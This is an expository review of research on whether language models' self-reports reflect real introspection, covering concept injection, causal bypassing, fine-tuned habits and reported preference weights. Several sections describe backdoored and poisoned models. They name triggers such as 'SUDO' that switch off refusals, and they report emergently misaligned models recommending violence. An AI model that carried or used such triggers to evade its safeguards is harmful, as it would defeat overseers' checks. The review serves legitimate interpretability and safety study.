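# Checking language models' self-reports without artificially changing their activations

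## Why a correct self-report may not show self-knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Users can ask it about itself, such as what habits it has, what its developers trained it on, how it will answer a question, or how it added two numbers. Each reply is a self-report, a statement about the model's own behavior, training or internal processing. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) hope that people could learn about a model's beliefs, goals and uncertainties from trustworthy self-reports, without having to reverse-engineer the model. To check a self-report, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning an independent record of the fact reported. The record may come from a habit the researcher trained into the model, the training data, measurements of the model's behavior,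 or an analysis of its internal computation.

Even with such a record, a correct report can mislead. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) until it regularly prefers a gamble to a sure payment. They then ask about its attitude to risk, and it answers, "I take risks." Real models have passed tests much like this one. The answer is true, but its match with the model's behavior doesn't show where the answer came from.

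### Four routes to the same answer

The report may be based on the model's current internal state. As a model processes text, it computes new activations, which are long lists of numbers, for every word. If something in those activations inclines the model toward gambles, and its report depends on the same thing, the report has the kind of source people usually associate with introspection.

The risk-taking model may also have recalled a stored self-description. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed while it runs, and could have stored "I take risks" in them just as it stores the capital of France. Or the model may have inferred the answer from the text in front of it. If the conversation already contains ten of its own gambles, or the question hints at the expected reply, the model can answer correctly without inspecting anything internal. It can also draw on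 general knowledge of AI assistants. A model trained on a lot of writing about chatbots can correctly guess that it is wordy, or that it will refuse to help with a burglary. Such a guess would probably be wrong for the risk-taking model's attitude to risk, but most assistants are alike in many other ways.

The report has the same wording in every case, and a difference appears only if the facts change. Suppose researchers could delete the model's preference for gambles and leave everything else in the model alone. A report based on the model's current state would change. A report based on a stored self-description or a guess from general knowledge would stay the same. A report inferred from the conversation would depend on the choices shown there.

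### Grounding and causal bypassing

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets conditions that a self-report must meet. The report must be accurate, which means that it matches the ground truth, whatever produced it. Some papers call this faithfulness. The report must also be grounded, which means that the state it describes caused it, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it gives that answer because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its architecture. Lindsey also requires that the state influence the report inside the model, without passing through the model's output. A model that infers from its own strange replies that someone has tampered with it does not meet this condition, because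 any other reader could infer the same thing from those replies.

A person's self-report can also be correct without being grounded in the mental process it describes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) gives the example of someone who has read that people generally judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind. That person can correctly say "I am doing it now" without having noticed themselves doing it.

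The standard test for grounding is to intervene: change the internal state and see whether the report changes. In the causal diagram that researchers hope for, one arrow runs from the intervention to the internal state and another from the state to the report. Morris and Plunkett point out that the same data can come from a diagram with a different shape. Here one arrow runs from the intervention to the state, a separate arrow runs from the intervention straight to the report, and nothing connects state and report. They call this causal bypassing. For the risk-taking model it would go as follows:

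1. Researchers fine-tune the model on examples of risky choices.
2. The training changes the weights so that the model prefers gambles.
3. The same training also leaves a stored self-description in the weights.
4. When someone asks about risk, the model recalls the description. The preference itself plays no part in the answer.
5. The researchers compare the answer with the model's choices and find that they agree.

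Morris and Plunkett note that the team that trained risk-seeking models had itself raised the possibility that the models' behavior and self-reports were "two different effects of the same training data." The same problem can also arise without fine-tuning. A hint in a prompt can influence a model's answer and also lead the model to mention the hint, without the influence on the answer having caused the mention.

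Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to report how strongly one chosen neuron (a single unit of the network) had responded to a given word. On new text, the reports correlated well with the true values. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, so a report based on the neuron itself would have followed the new value. For neurons in the late layers (a model processes text in a series of layers), at positions before the end of the text, the correlation dropped to chance. The model had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from correlated signals, bypassing the neuron itself. Some early-layer neurons reached correlations as high as 0.86 near the question. When the researchers also overwrote values during training and taught the model to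 report the replacements, most of the bypassing disappeared.

Tang and colleagues' repair helped most on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. This fits Morris and Plunkett's view that grounding matters because training cannot supply a stored self-description for every situation, and a safety researcher would most want a reliable report in the unfamiliar ones.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

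A grounded report can still be of little use if anyone else could have produced it. In philosophy of mind, privileged access is the special relation people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that people know whether they are hungry without watching their own behavior. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a definition of introspection for language models that doesn't require privileged access. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report.

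Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) respond with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report. But anyone else in the room could have learned of the fever the same way, by reading the thermometer.

Song and colleagues' own definition therefore compares the model with an outsider. A model has privileged access to its internal state if the process by which it learns about that state is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Computation here means the amount of calculation, so slow hardware does not count toward it. The model's process need not be perfectly reliable. Without the limit on computation, almost nothing would qualify, because an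 outsider with a copy of the weights could rerun the model and measure every activation. In Song and colleagues' experiments, on a setting that controls how random a model's output is, the models showed no such advantage over an outsider.

The outsider's evidence matters as much as its computing power. A fine-tuned model that recalls "I take risks" will easily predict its own choices better than an outsider who sees only the question. If the outsider can also see a few hundred of the model's past choices, that advantage may vanish, even though the model has not changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes from the evidence so far that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

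Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation, meaning processing that represents the model's own internal states as states rather than only using them. Depending on an internal state is not enough, since every layer of a language model takes the previous layer's activations as input. For example, a model that labels a film review as positive computes the label from its activations, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment.

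They also describe a mechanism that would let a model pass most tests without self-knowledge. Suppose tampering makes a model's activations unusually large overall, and a feature that responds to large activations directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered." The report would be accurate and grounded, but producing it would take no more self-representation than a metal strip needs to bend in the heat. In their view, better evidence would be a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, does not respond when activations are large for ordinary reasons, and is used by the model, for instance to hedge its answers. They hold that behavior alone cannot show whether a report depends on self-representation, and they admit that they have no direct test. Lindsey sets a similar requirement, which he calls metacognitive representation, and says that his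 experiments support it only indirectly.

### Concept injection and its critics

The best-known test of grounding is concept injection. Lindsey records a model's activations on a prompt about a word such as "bread" and subtracts its average activations on prompts about other words, which leaves a vector that stands for bread. He then tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asks whether it detects one, adding the vector to its activations while it processes this prompt. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

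Researchers who artificially change a model's activations know exactly what state they put there, but the method's limits give them good reasons to look for ground truth elsewhere. Lindsey concedes that the setting is unlike anything models encounter in training or use, and that it is unclear how the results carry over. A model might pass by detecting that something is abnormal, and Tang and colleagues warn that this mechanism may not help it report states that arise naturally. A model can also fail to report a state it has. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a "pain" state that changed a model's behavior and remained readable in its activations, yet the reports exceeded those of matched controls in only one comparison, by 2.2 percentage points.

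Models also seem to detect injections without identifying most of their content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple." If the model had partly identified the injected concepts, its wrong guesses should have resembled them. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, recovered some content from a smaller Qwen model. With a helpful prompt, its internal signals carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, out of about 3.2 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injected vector makes its concept more likely to come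 up whether or not the model recognizes the injection.

Instead of injecting a concept, Singh and colleagues opened some prompts with sentences telling the model that it was obsessed with one, then asked the usual question. Google's Gemma-3-27B classed 48.5% of these manipulated prompts as injections, against 10.9% of the real injections. The only answers offered were injection or nothing, so the model had no correct label for a manipulated prompt. Adding "prompt manipulation" as a third answer did not eliminate the confusion. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B labeled real injections as injections 40.2% of the time and as prompt manipulations 37.6% of the time.

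It is disputed whether injection avoids causal bypassing. Morris and Plunkett at first thought it did. A vector for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of being injected, so they saw no path from the vector to "yes, I detect an injection" except through the altered state. Naming the concept is weaker evidence, because a bread vector makes a model talk about bread whether or not it detects the injection. They later added a note that even the yes-or-no answer might be subject to bypassing, because the vector could push the model toward talking about bread, and the quickest way to do that with this prompt is to begin with "yes."

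Lindsey tested that explanation by telling the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could talk about the injected concept just as easily after answering "no." Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, got similar results with open models, even when the prompt penalized any mention of a concept. In Gemma-3-27B, they traced part of the mechanism to features just after the point of injection, which respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise produce a default "no."

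In Lederman and Mahowald's controls, Qwen under strong injection at one layer agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often at that layer when asked the real question, whether it had been injected itself, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that someone had injected a different model. So for some models and layers, the disturbance itself probably causes the "yes." Singh and colleagues accept the circuit that Macar and colleagues found, but observe that it fits plain anomaly detection as well as introspection.

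### States that nobody implanted, and the outsider's score

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) sorts self-report studies partly by whether the reported state is natural. In this sense, a check makes no artificial changes if nobody has implanted the reported state in the model's activations. Researchers may still train a habit into the weights, and the model's ordinary processing then produces the behavior. They may also intervene to study how the model works. Activation patching, for example, replaces part of the model's activations with those from another input to see what the replaced part contributes.

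Without injection, it is harder to show that a correct self-report depends on the fact it describes. If the model learned the reported habit through fine-tuning, causal bypassing is a risk again. If the model already had the trait, there may be no intervention at all, and then a match between report and fact doesn't show what the report depends on. These checks therefore rely heavily on comparison with an outside predictor of the same facts, which can be another model, a classifier or an average over other models.

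Psychologists have for decades compared people's self-reports with outside observers' guesses. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people which word lists had influenced their answers, and asked outside observers to guess the same thing. The observers' guesses correlated closely with the subjects' own guesses but not with the real influences. *LLM Introspection Research Is Missing Nisbett & Wilson's Control Group* (2026), a forum post, criticizes the language-model experiments collected under one discussion site's introspection tag for lacking this comparison, without which a good score is hard to interpret.

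An invented example shows how hard. A model predicts its own behavior on 100 questions and gets 80% right. An outside predictor gets 78% right on another 100 questions of the same kind. The difference is 2 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in that difference, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.058,

or about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +13 points, so the model may well be worse at predicting itself than the outsider is. If the outsider had scored 55%, the gap would have been 25 points with a standard error of about 6.4, far too large to put down to luck. The model's own score is 80% both times. To bring a true gap of 2 points up to twice its standard error, the researchers would need about 3,300 questions for each predictor.

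## Models that describe habits and backdoors given to them by fine-tuning

The risk-taking model in the previous section has a real counterpart in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025). Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned language models to show particular habits, known as planted behaviors, and found that the models could then describe those habits without being trained to do so.

### Habits that the training data show but never name

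The test only works if the training data contain the habit and no description of it. The data for risk were 288 multiple-choice questions. *Interim Research Report*, a forum post about a replication, gives an example in which the model chooses which of two memes to post online. One will certainly get 100 likes, and the other will get either 1,000 or none. The model answers with a single letter. One version of the training data always rewards the gamble, and another the safe option. The gamble is A in some questions and B in others, so learning to prefer a letter doesn't help.

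According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the training data about the gambles did not contain words like "risk." But when researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe itself after training on this data, it called its approach to decisions "bold" and "risk-seeking."

The training data for insecure code were 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with an unmentioned security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code. When asked to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15.

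In the word-eliciting game, Make Me Say, the model chats with a user and tries to get the user to say a secret word, such as "ring," without saying it first or revealing that there is a game. The training conversations show the model steering toward the word but contain no statement of its aim. To report this habit, the model has to name the word its remarks were leading up to, which is harder than rating itself on a familiar scale such as risk.

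Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained adapters, small sets of added weights, and left the original model unchanged. In some questions about risk, they asked the model for a preference ("risk or safety") or a number from 0 to 100. In another, they told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. The table gives the share of answers they classed as self-aware. The last column is from an experiment described later.

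| Habit | Model | Adapter on every layer | Minimal adapter on one layer | Single vector from the minimal adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 82% | 85% | 76% |
| Word game, "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 66% | 64% |
| Word game, "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 68% | 56% | 53% |

The scores for the word game are lower but may be the most impressive, because some of its questions are hard to answer correctly by chance. In one, the model has to give a dictionary definition of the word it wants the user to say. In another, it chooses from ten words, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. A third question provides much weaker evidence, because the model is told that the user has said "ring" and is asked how it feels.

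### What the separate conversations rule out

The model makes its choices in one conversation and describes itself in another, so it can't see its gambles when it answers a question about risk and can't infer the answer from them. General knowledge of AI assistants is also a poor explanation, because it would suggest the same answer to the model trained on gambles and the model trained on safe options, yet the two describe themselves differently.

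The remaining explanations are a stored self-description and some dependence on the model's current state. Betley and colleagues concede that they can't tell which is right, so causal bypassing remains possible.

Later work on how the training changes the model internally suggests a third possibility. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on the risk data and measured what the adapter added to the activations. It added nearly the same vector, apart from its sign and length, at every word they checked, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, although an adapter could in principle alter activations differently for every input. For the model trained to play safe, the words closest to this vector included "cautious," "lowering," and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Kannada.

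Wang and colleagues then discarded the adapter and trained a single constant vector to add to the original model. With it, the model described its attitude to risk at least as well as the fine-tuned one. Bozoukov and colleagues also trained vectors directly, and these scored at least as high as the minimal adapter, with 87% for insecure code and, in the word game, 66% for "ring" and 61% for "spring." The last column of the table gives results for a different vector, which they extracted from the minimal adapter's effect on the activations. It matched the adapter for risk and did somewhat worse for the other habits. The vectors were specific to their habits. When Bozoukov and colleagues added the vector for insecure code to a Qwen model and asked about risk, only about 10% of the answers counted as self-aware.

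So one small change can produce both the choices and the description. This doesn't fit the simplest form of causal bypassing, in which the weights store the sentence "I take risks" separately from the preference. Removing the vector should remove both the gambling and the report, so the report is grounded in that limited sense.

Such a self-description may still not be about the model itself. A model that is biased toward risk in everything it processes will choose gambles and will also favor words like "bold" when completing a description of anyone. The bread vector in concept injection raises the same problem. *Interim Research Report* tested this by rewriting the self-report questions without the word "you." The fine-tuned models answered the impersonal versions in much the same way.

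A commenter on the post objected that asking whether safety or risk is better still draws on the model's general tendencies, so the similar answers are unsurprising. Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave differently when speaking as different personas. The models described each persona's habits without mixing them up, which a general tendency doesn't easily explain.

### When the report and the behavior come apart

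If a model's self-report depends on a behavior, undoing the behavior should change the report. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They used emergent misalignment, a side effect that Betley's group had discovered in models trained to write insecure code. Narrow training on bad answers can make a model harmful in general, so that it recommends violence in reply to harmless questions, for example.

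Vaugrante and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' replies for harmfulness and asked the models to rate themselves. One version of the question asked indirectly, by telling models to reply in German if they were harmless and in French if they were harmful.

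On a scale from 0 to 1, the models first rated their own misalignment near 0.04. Their ratings averaged 0.62 after training on wrong trivia answers and 0.14 after the corrective training. Measured harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71, then fell to 0.43. Across all 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79.

But harmfulness fell much less than the self-ratings did. The full-size trivia model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. Judging from the averages, the two smaller models' harmfulness fell only from about 0.67 to about 0.55, yet their self-ratings dropped too. If those ratings depended on what made the models harmful, they should have stayed high. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, whereas the self-ratings are averages. A model that had mostly recovered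 but still gave an occasional terrible answer would show the same pattern.

In a post about the work, *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, the team says its design can't rule out that the models learned their self-description as part of a harmful persona. A model that has learned to act like a villain may call itself harmful because villains are harmful. The team thinks two results count against this explanation. The ratings fell when the harmful behavior did, although no training example was labeled as a correction, and the indirect question about languages gave similar results. Neither result is decisive, because the corrective training could have replaced the villain and its self-description with those of an ordinary assistant, and the question about languages still mentions harmful and harmless models.

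Models rarely report some of the habits that fine-tuning gives them. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes. One version was trained on recipes that used substitutes, and another was rewarded for leaving the ingredients out. The share of dishes for which the model avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal then asked the models to list the ingredients they would use, followed by those a traditional chef would add but they would avoid. Before training, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five ingredients. After training, the version that learned from recipes named 0.16 and the rewarded version named 0.07.

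The starting figure can't reflect self-knowledge, because the untrained model had no rule to report. The figure probably dropped because training had made the five words less likely in any context, and the model needed those words to list what it avoided. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, the untrained model mentioned at least one of the five 93% of the time, while the trained versions did so 36% and 14% of the time. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the training data didn't help.

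The same models did better when Agarwal asked which ingredients they would personally use. Their answers correctly predicted whether each of the five would be missing from a recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a predictor based only on how often the model left out each ingredient. Agarwal warns that some of this margin may come from the dish, since a Scandinavian salmon recipe has no soy sauce with or without training. Listing the ingredients is also much like writing the recipe, which makes it a weak test of self-knowledge. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" has a similar weakness, because answering it is itself a choice between risk and safety.

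How much a question reveals also matters. The questions about risk and code name the trait and ask only to what extent the model has it. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used more open questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. Without extra training in disclosure, Qwen3 models of three sizes stated their planted behaviors less than 10% of the time.

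### Saying that there is a backdoor

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For instance, Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks only if the prompt contained a certain phrase. They then asked the models, without using the phrase, whether their behavior depended in some unusual way on a feature of the user's message.

Testing a backdoored model without its trigger rules out one explanation that is available for the ordinary risk models. Those models always lean toward risk, which can affect all their self-reports. A model with a backdoor behaves normally when the trigger is absent. If it correctly reports the backdoor then, the risky behavior can't be the source of the answer, because that behavior isn't active. The answer must come from something the training left behind, such as the learned link between trigger and behavior,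 or a stored description of that link. A correct answer is therefore better evidence that the model contains information about its own dispositions, but it isn't evidence that the model can observe its current state.

The training itself might also make a model more likely to report something odd about itself, so the control models need equally odd training. Betley and colleagues used control models whose training data contained the same trigger and the same risky choices, but with no connection between the two. They found that models with a real backdoor could sometimes correctly report having one.

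This result has not replicated well. Wang and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B a backdoor that worked almost perfectly, but the model did worse than the original model on questions about the backdoor. In the same kind of experiment, described in *Interim Research Report*, both the untrained model and the control model claimed to have a backdoor more often than the models that had one. The post suggests that Gemma might be too small or that the original result might have been luck.

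A commenter pointed out that the replication, unlike the original, had taught the model to play safe whenever the trigger was absent. Having a hidden backdoor sounds unsafe, so this training may also have taught the model to deny having one. A second attempt followed the original more closely and had the model behave normally without the trigger. This time the control model did claim a backdoor less often than the models that had one. But the untrained model, which had no backdoor, claimed one just as often as they did, so a "yes" from any of these models was very weak evidence of a backdoor.

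### Recognizing the trigger and stating it

Betley and colleagues also asked the models to identify the trigger. The models picked the right one from several options more often than chance, but they generally failed to state it unaided.

Choosing the trigger from a list is easier, partly because there are fewer possible answers. The model can also read each option and work out what behavior would follow, and training has taught it to go in that direction, from trigger to behavior. But because the real trigger is one of the options in the prompt, the backdoor may be partly active while the model answers. A correct choice therefore lacks the advantage of a correct yes-or-no answer.

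To state the trigger, the model has to work backward from the behavior to the phrase that causes it. Language models are bad at this kind of reversal. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A." A model that has learned a country's capital from sentences that begin with the country may be unable to name the country when given the capital. Similarly, a model can respond to a trigger every time and still be unable to produce it.

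One remedy is to add reversed copies of the training examples. Each copy pairs a response with the question of which request probably led to it, and the correct answer is the original request, including the trigger. To test the trained models, Betley and colleagues showed them a response of the planted kind, asked for a request that would produce it, and checked whether the trigger appeared in the answer. Larger models, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, could state some triggers. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the reports of risk, which models gave without being trained to, because here the models had practiced writing the trigger as an answer and the test question was very close to the reversed examples.

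### *From Poisoned to Aware*

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, set a stricter test. They define backdoor self-awareness as a model's ability to state its exact trigger when given a prompt that lacks the trigger but would activate the backdoor if the trigger were added. In one experiment, a model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the word "SUDO". They show it a harmful request without that word, explain what a backdoor is and what kind of misbehavior this one causes, and ask it to reason about itself and propose a trigger.

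Their score, AWARENESS@k, gives credit for partly correct answers. The model makes k guesses for each prompt. Each guess s′ is compared with the real trigger s by their overlap,

|s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|,

which is the number of elements they share divided by the number of different elements in the two together. Counted by words, the guess "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" would score 1/2 against "SUDO." The best of the k guesses counts, and the final score is the average over all prompts. This is generous, because the researchers use the real trigger to pick out the best guess.

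Even so, ordinary fine-tuned models scored 0 no matter how many guesses they had. Reversed examples barely helped when Shen and colleagues tried them on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose trigger was "Current year: 2024." With 200 guesses per prompt, one model scored 0.02 and the other 0.042. They suggest that models of this size reason too poorly to benefit, and that the backdoors were more complex than those in the earlier work.

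They therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely:

1. The model sees one of 100 prompts without the trigger and proposes several triggers.
2. The researchers attach each proposal to ten such prompts and give them to a frozen copy of the backdoored model.
3. Another model judges how often the frozen copy misbehaves.
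4. The proposal earns a reward for the share of misbehavior it causes, and more if it is short.

The reward calculation does not use the real trigger. In one run, the model first proposed "fake weight loss drug," a phrase from the request it was given, and received a reward of 0.09. Later it proposed "SUDO" with an extra word, which scored 0.833, and finally "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.975. Good guesses were so rare at first that the researchers had to store them and feed them back into the training. In a run without this store, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but never settled on it.

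Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors this way, with five guesses per prompt. Scores were at most 0.008 before the added stage and ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards. In four of the five cases, the reward jumped suddenly. The lowest final score was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which were enough to set off the backdoor. The researchers also retrained the jailbreak model to refuse requests containing the triggers it had named, which reduced the real trigger's success rate from 79% to under 5%.

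The trained model can state its trigger, but it may have found it by trial and error. Training tested each proposal on a copy of the model and reinforced whatever worked. By the end, training has stored "SUDO" in the weights as a self-description. The code model also found phrases that nobody had planted but that still made the copy write insecure code, as one would expect from a search for anything effective.

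The model did contribute something, since it has to propose a trigger before a reward can reinforce that proposal. "SUDO" might occur to any model because it resembles a well-known command for overriding a computer's permissions, but the other triggers included "brutally Scottish" and the sequence "cf, mn, bb, az," which an outsider would be unlikely to guess. The added stage also failed when the researchers left out the reversed examples beforehand. Those examples had evidently made the model more likely to propose the real trigger, even though it almost never stated the trigger when asked.

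GCG, an outside method that searches for triggers using the model's weights, did much worse. When the model was retrained against the phrases GCG found, the real jailbreak trigger still worked more than 70% of the time. But this comparison doesn't establish privileged access, because the model had seen more evidence than GCG had. The model's reversed examples came from the poisoned training data, in which 1,000 of the 10,000 original examples contained "SUDO." Anyone with the data needed to make those reversed examples could also search it for an odd word that keeps appearing next to harmful requests.

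## Reporting preference weights chosen at random

A model's statement that it is risk-seeking carries little information, because there are only two possible answers and a guess is often right. Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris, Keerthi Reddy and Jorge Morales used a harder test in *Self-Interpretability* (May 2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose between products and services according to randomly generated preferences, then asked each model to report those preferences as 500 numbers on a scale from −100 to 100.

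### Choosing on behalf of Macbeth

Plunkett and colleagues asked the model to imagine being a character making a purchase, such as Macbeth buying a condo or Jason Bourne buying a central vacuum system. Each question described two options by five numerical attributes (for the vacuum system these include suction power, noise and hose reach), and the model answered A or B. They used GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100 settings, each with its own character and type of purchase, and curated them lightly by hand. For each setting they drew five random weights, one per attribute. A positive weight means that the character wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight means less. The weights determined the correct answer in 5,000 training examples but never appeared in the text.

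Using characters kept the settings distinct and avoided a conflict with any earlier training to deny having preferences. Plunkett and colleagues later got similar results when the models chose for themselves.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, write the value of an option x to the character, its utility, as

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

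where xᵢ is the option's measurement on attribute i, pᵢ is the character's weight on that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values the attribute can take. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, so that square feet and decibels can go into the same sum. The character prefers the option with the higher total.

In an invented example with two attributes, Prometheus is choosing a hotel. Rooms range from 200 to 600 square feet and from 30 to 70 decibels of noise. His weight is −40 on size and +100 on noise, so he prefers small, loud rooms.

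| Hotel | Room size | Noise | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 sq ft (scaled: 0.75) | 40 dB (scaled: 0.25) | −40 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.25 = −5 |
| B | 300 sq ft (scaled: 0.25) | 50 dB (scaled: 0.50) | −40 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.50 = 40 |

The correct answer is B, although most guests would prefer A. During training the model gets only the letter B, which narrows the weights down very little. Hotel B is the right choice whenever the weight on noise is more than twice the weight on size, so a weight of 10 on size and 30 on noise would have produced the same answer. A model can learn what Prometheus likes only by combining many choices.

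### Recovering the weights from the choices

Fine-tuning doesn't always give a model exactly the preference weights that researchers intended. A model's correct description of its preferences might therefore differ from the random weights it was supposed to learn. Plunkett and colleagues used the model's choices to estimate the weights it actually used, and took these estimates as the ground truth.

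They did this by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur. For every pair of options, the researcher computes dᵢ, the difference between A and B on attribute i divided by that attribute's range. For the two hotels, d is 0.5 for size and −0.25 for noise. The method assumes that the model picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + b₅d₅))

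and looks for the coefficients b that best fit all the choices together. These coefficients are the recovered weights, except that their overall size also depends on how consistent the model is. With coefficients of −4 for size and 10 for noise, a model would pick hotel A about 1% of the time. With −2 and 5 it would pick A about 10% of the time. Both models have Prometheus's preferences in the right proportion, but the second makes more exceptions.

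Atkinson and colleagues remove this difference by rescaling the coefficients so that the largest is 100. They also fit the regression to the model's probabilities for "A" and "B", since a 98% probability of "A" reveals more about the model's preferences than a 52% probability.

The fine-tuning had worked well. According to Singh and colleagues, the recovered weights correlated with the random ones at r = .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other in this way.)

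### How closely the reports matched

To get a self-report, the researchers started a new conversation with the same character and the same kind of purchase. They asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute and told it to answer with five numbers and no decision. The reported weights correlated with the recovered ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

That is a moderate match, and a model could achieve it without having learned the weights as quantities. A model might have learned only whether the character likes or dislikes each attribute, and report +50 or −50 accordingly. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, its reports will correlate with them at about .87 if it gets every direction right, and at about .54, the same as GPT-4o's, if it gets 81% of them right. So a correlation of this size could come from a fairly accurate list of likes and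 dislikes. That list would still cover 500 separate preferences, many of them contrary to ordinary taste, which is far more than a model needs to describe itself as risk-seeking.

### What the random weights and separate conversations rule out

Singh and colleagues, who are skeptical of most claims about introspection in language models, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature. A model can't infer that Prometheus wants a noisy hotel from common sense or from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

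Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the original models the same questions. Their reports had correlations of only .10 and −.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights. With 500 weights, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√500, or .045, so the .10 might not be due to chance. The fine-tuned models had not followed the random weights perfectly, and Plunkett and colleagues suspect that some of the deviations came from common sense, such as a lingering preference for larger condos. The original models would share that preference, which could explain a small correlation. But a correlation of .10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the weights, compared with about 29% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o's reports.

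As with the risk-taking models, the model can't infer its answer from its earlier choices because the conversations are separate. The self-report question also doesn't indicate which of its two options the character would choose.

Singh and colleagues point out that an outsider who can watch the model choose can estimate the weights from its behavior, which is how the researchers obtained their ground truth. This doesn't require many choices. In the version of the task used by Atkinson and colleagues, the regression needed 16 choices per character, while each set of reported weights was an average over 24 reports. The models therefore have an advantage over someone who sees only the question, but these results are no evidence that they have one over someone who has seen their choices.

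Research on people has included such an outsider. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between rental homes or between movies, each described by nine attributes, and then to report how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between the weights a person reported and those recovered from their choices averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of movies.

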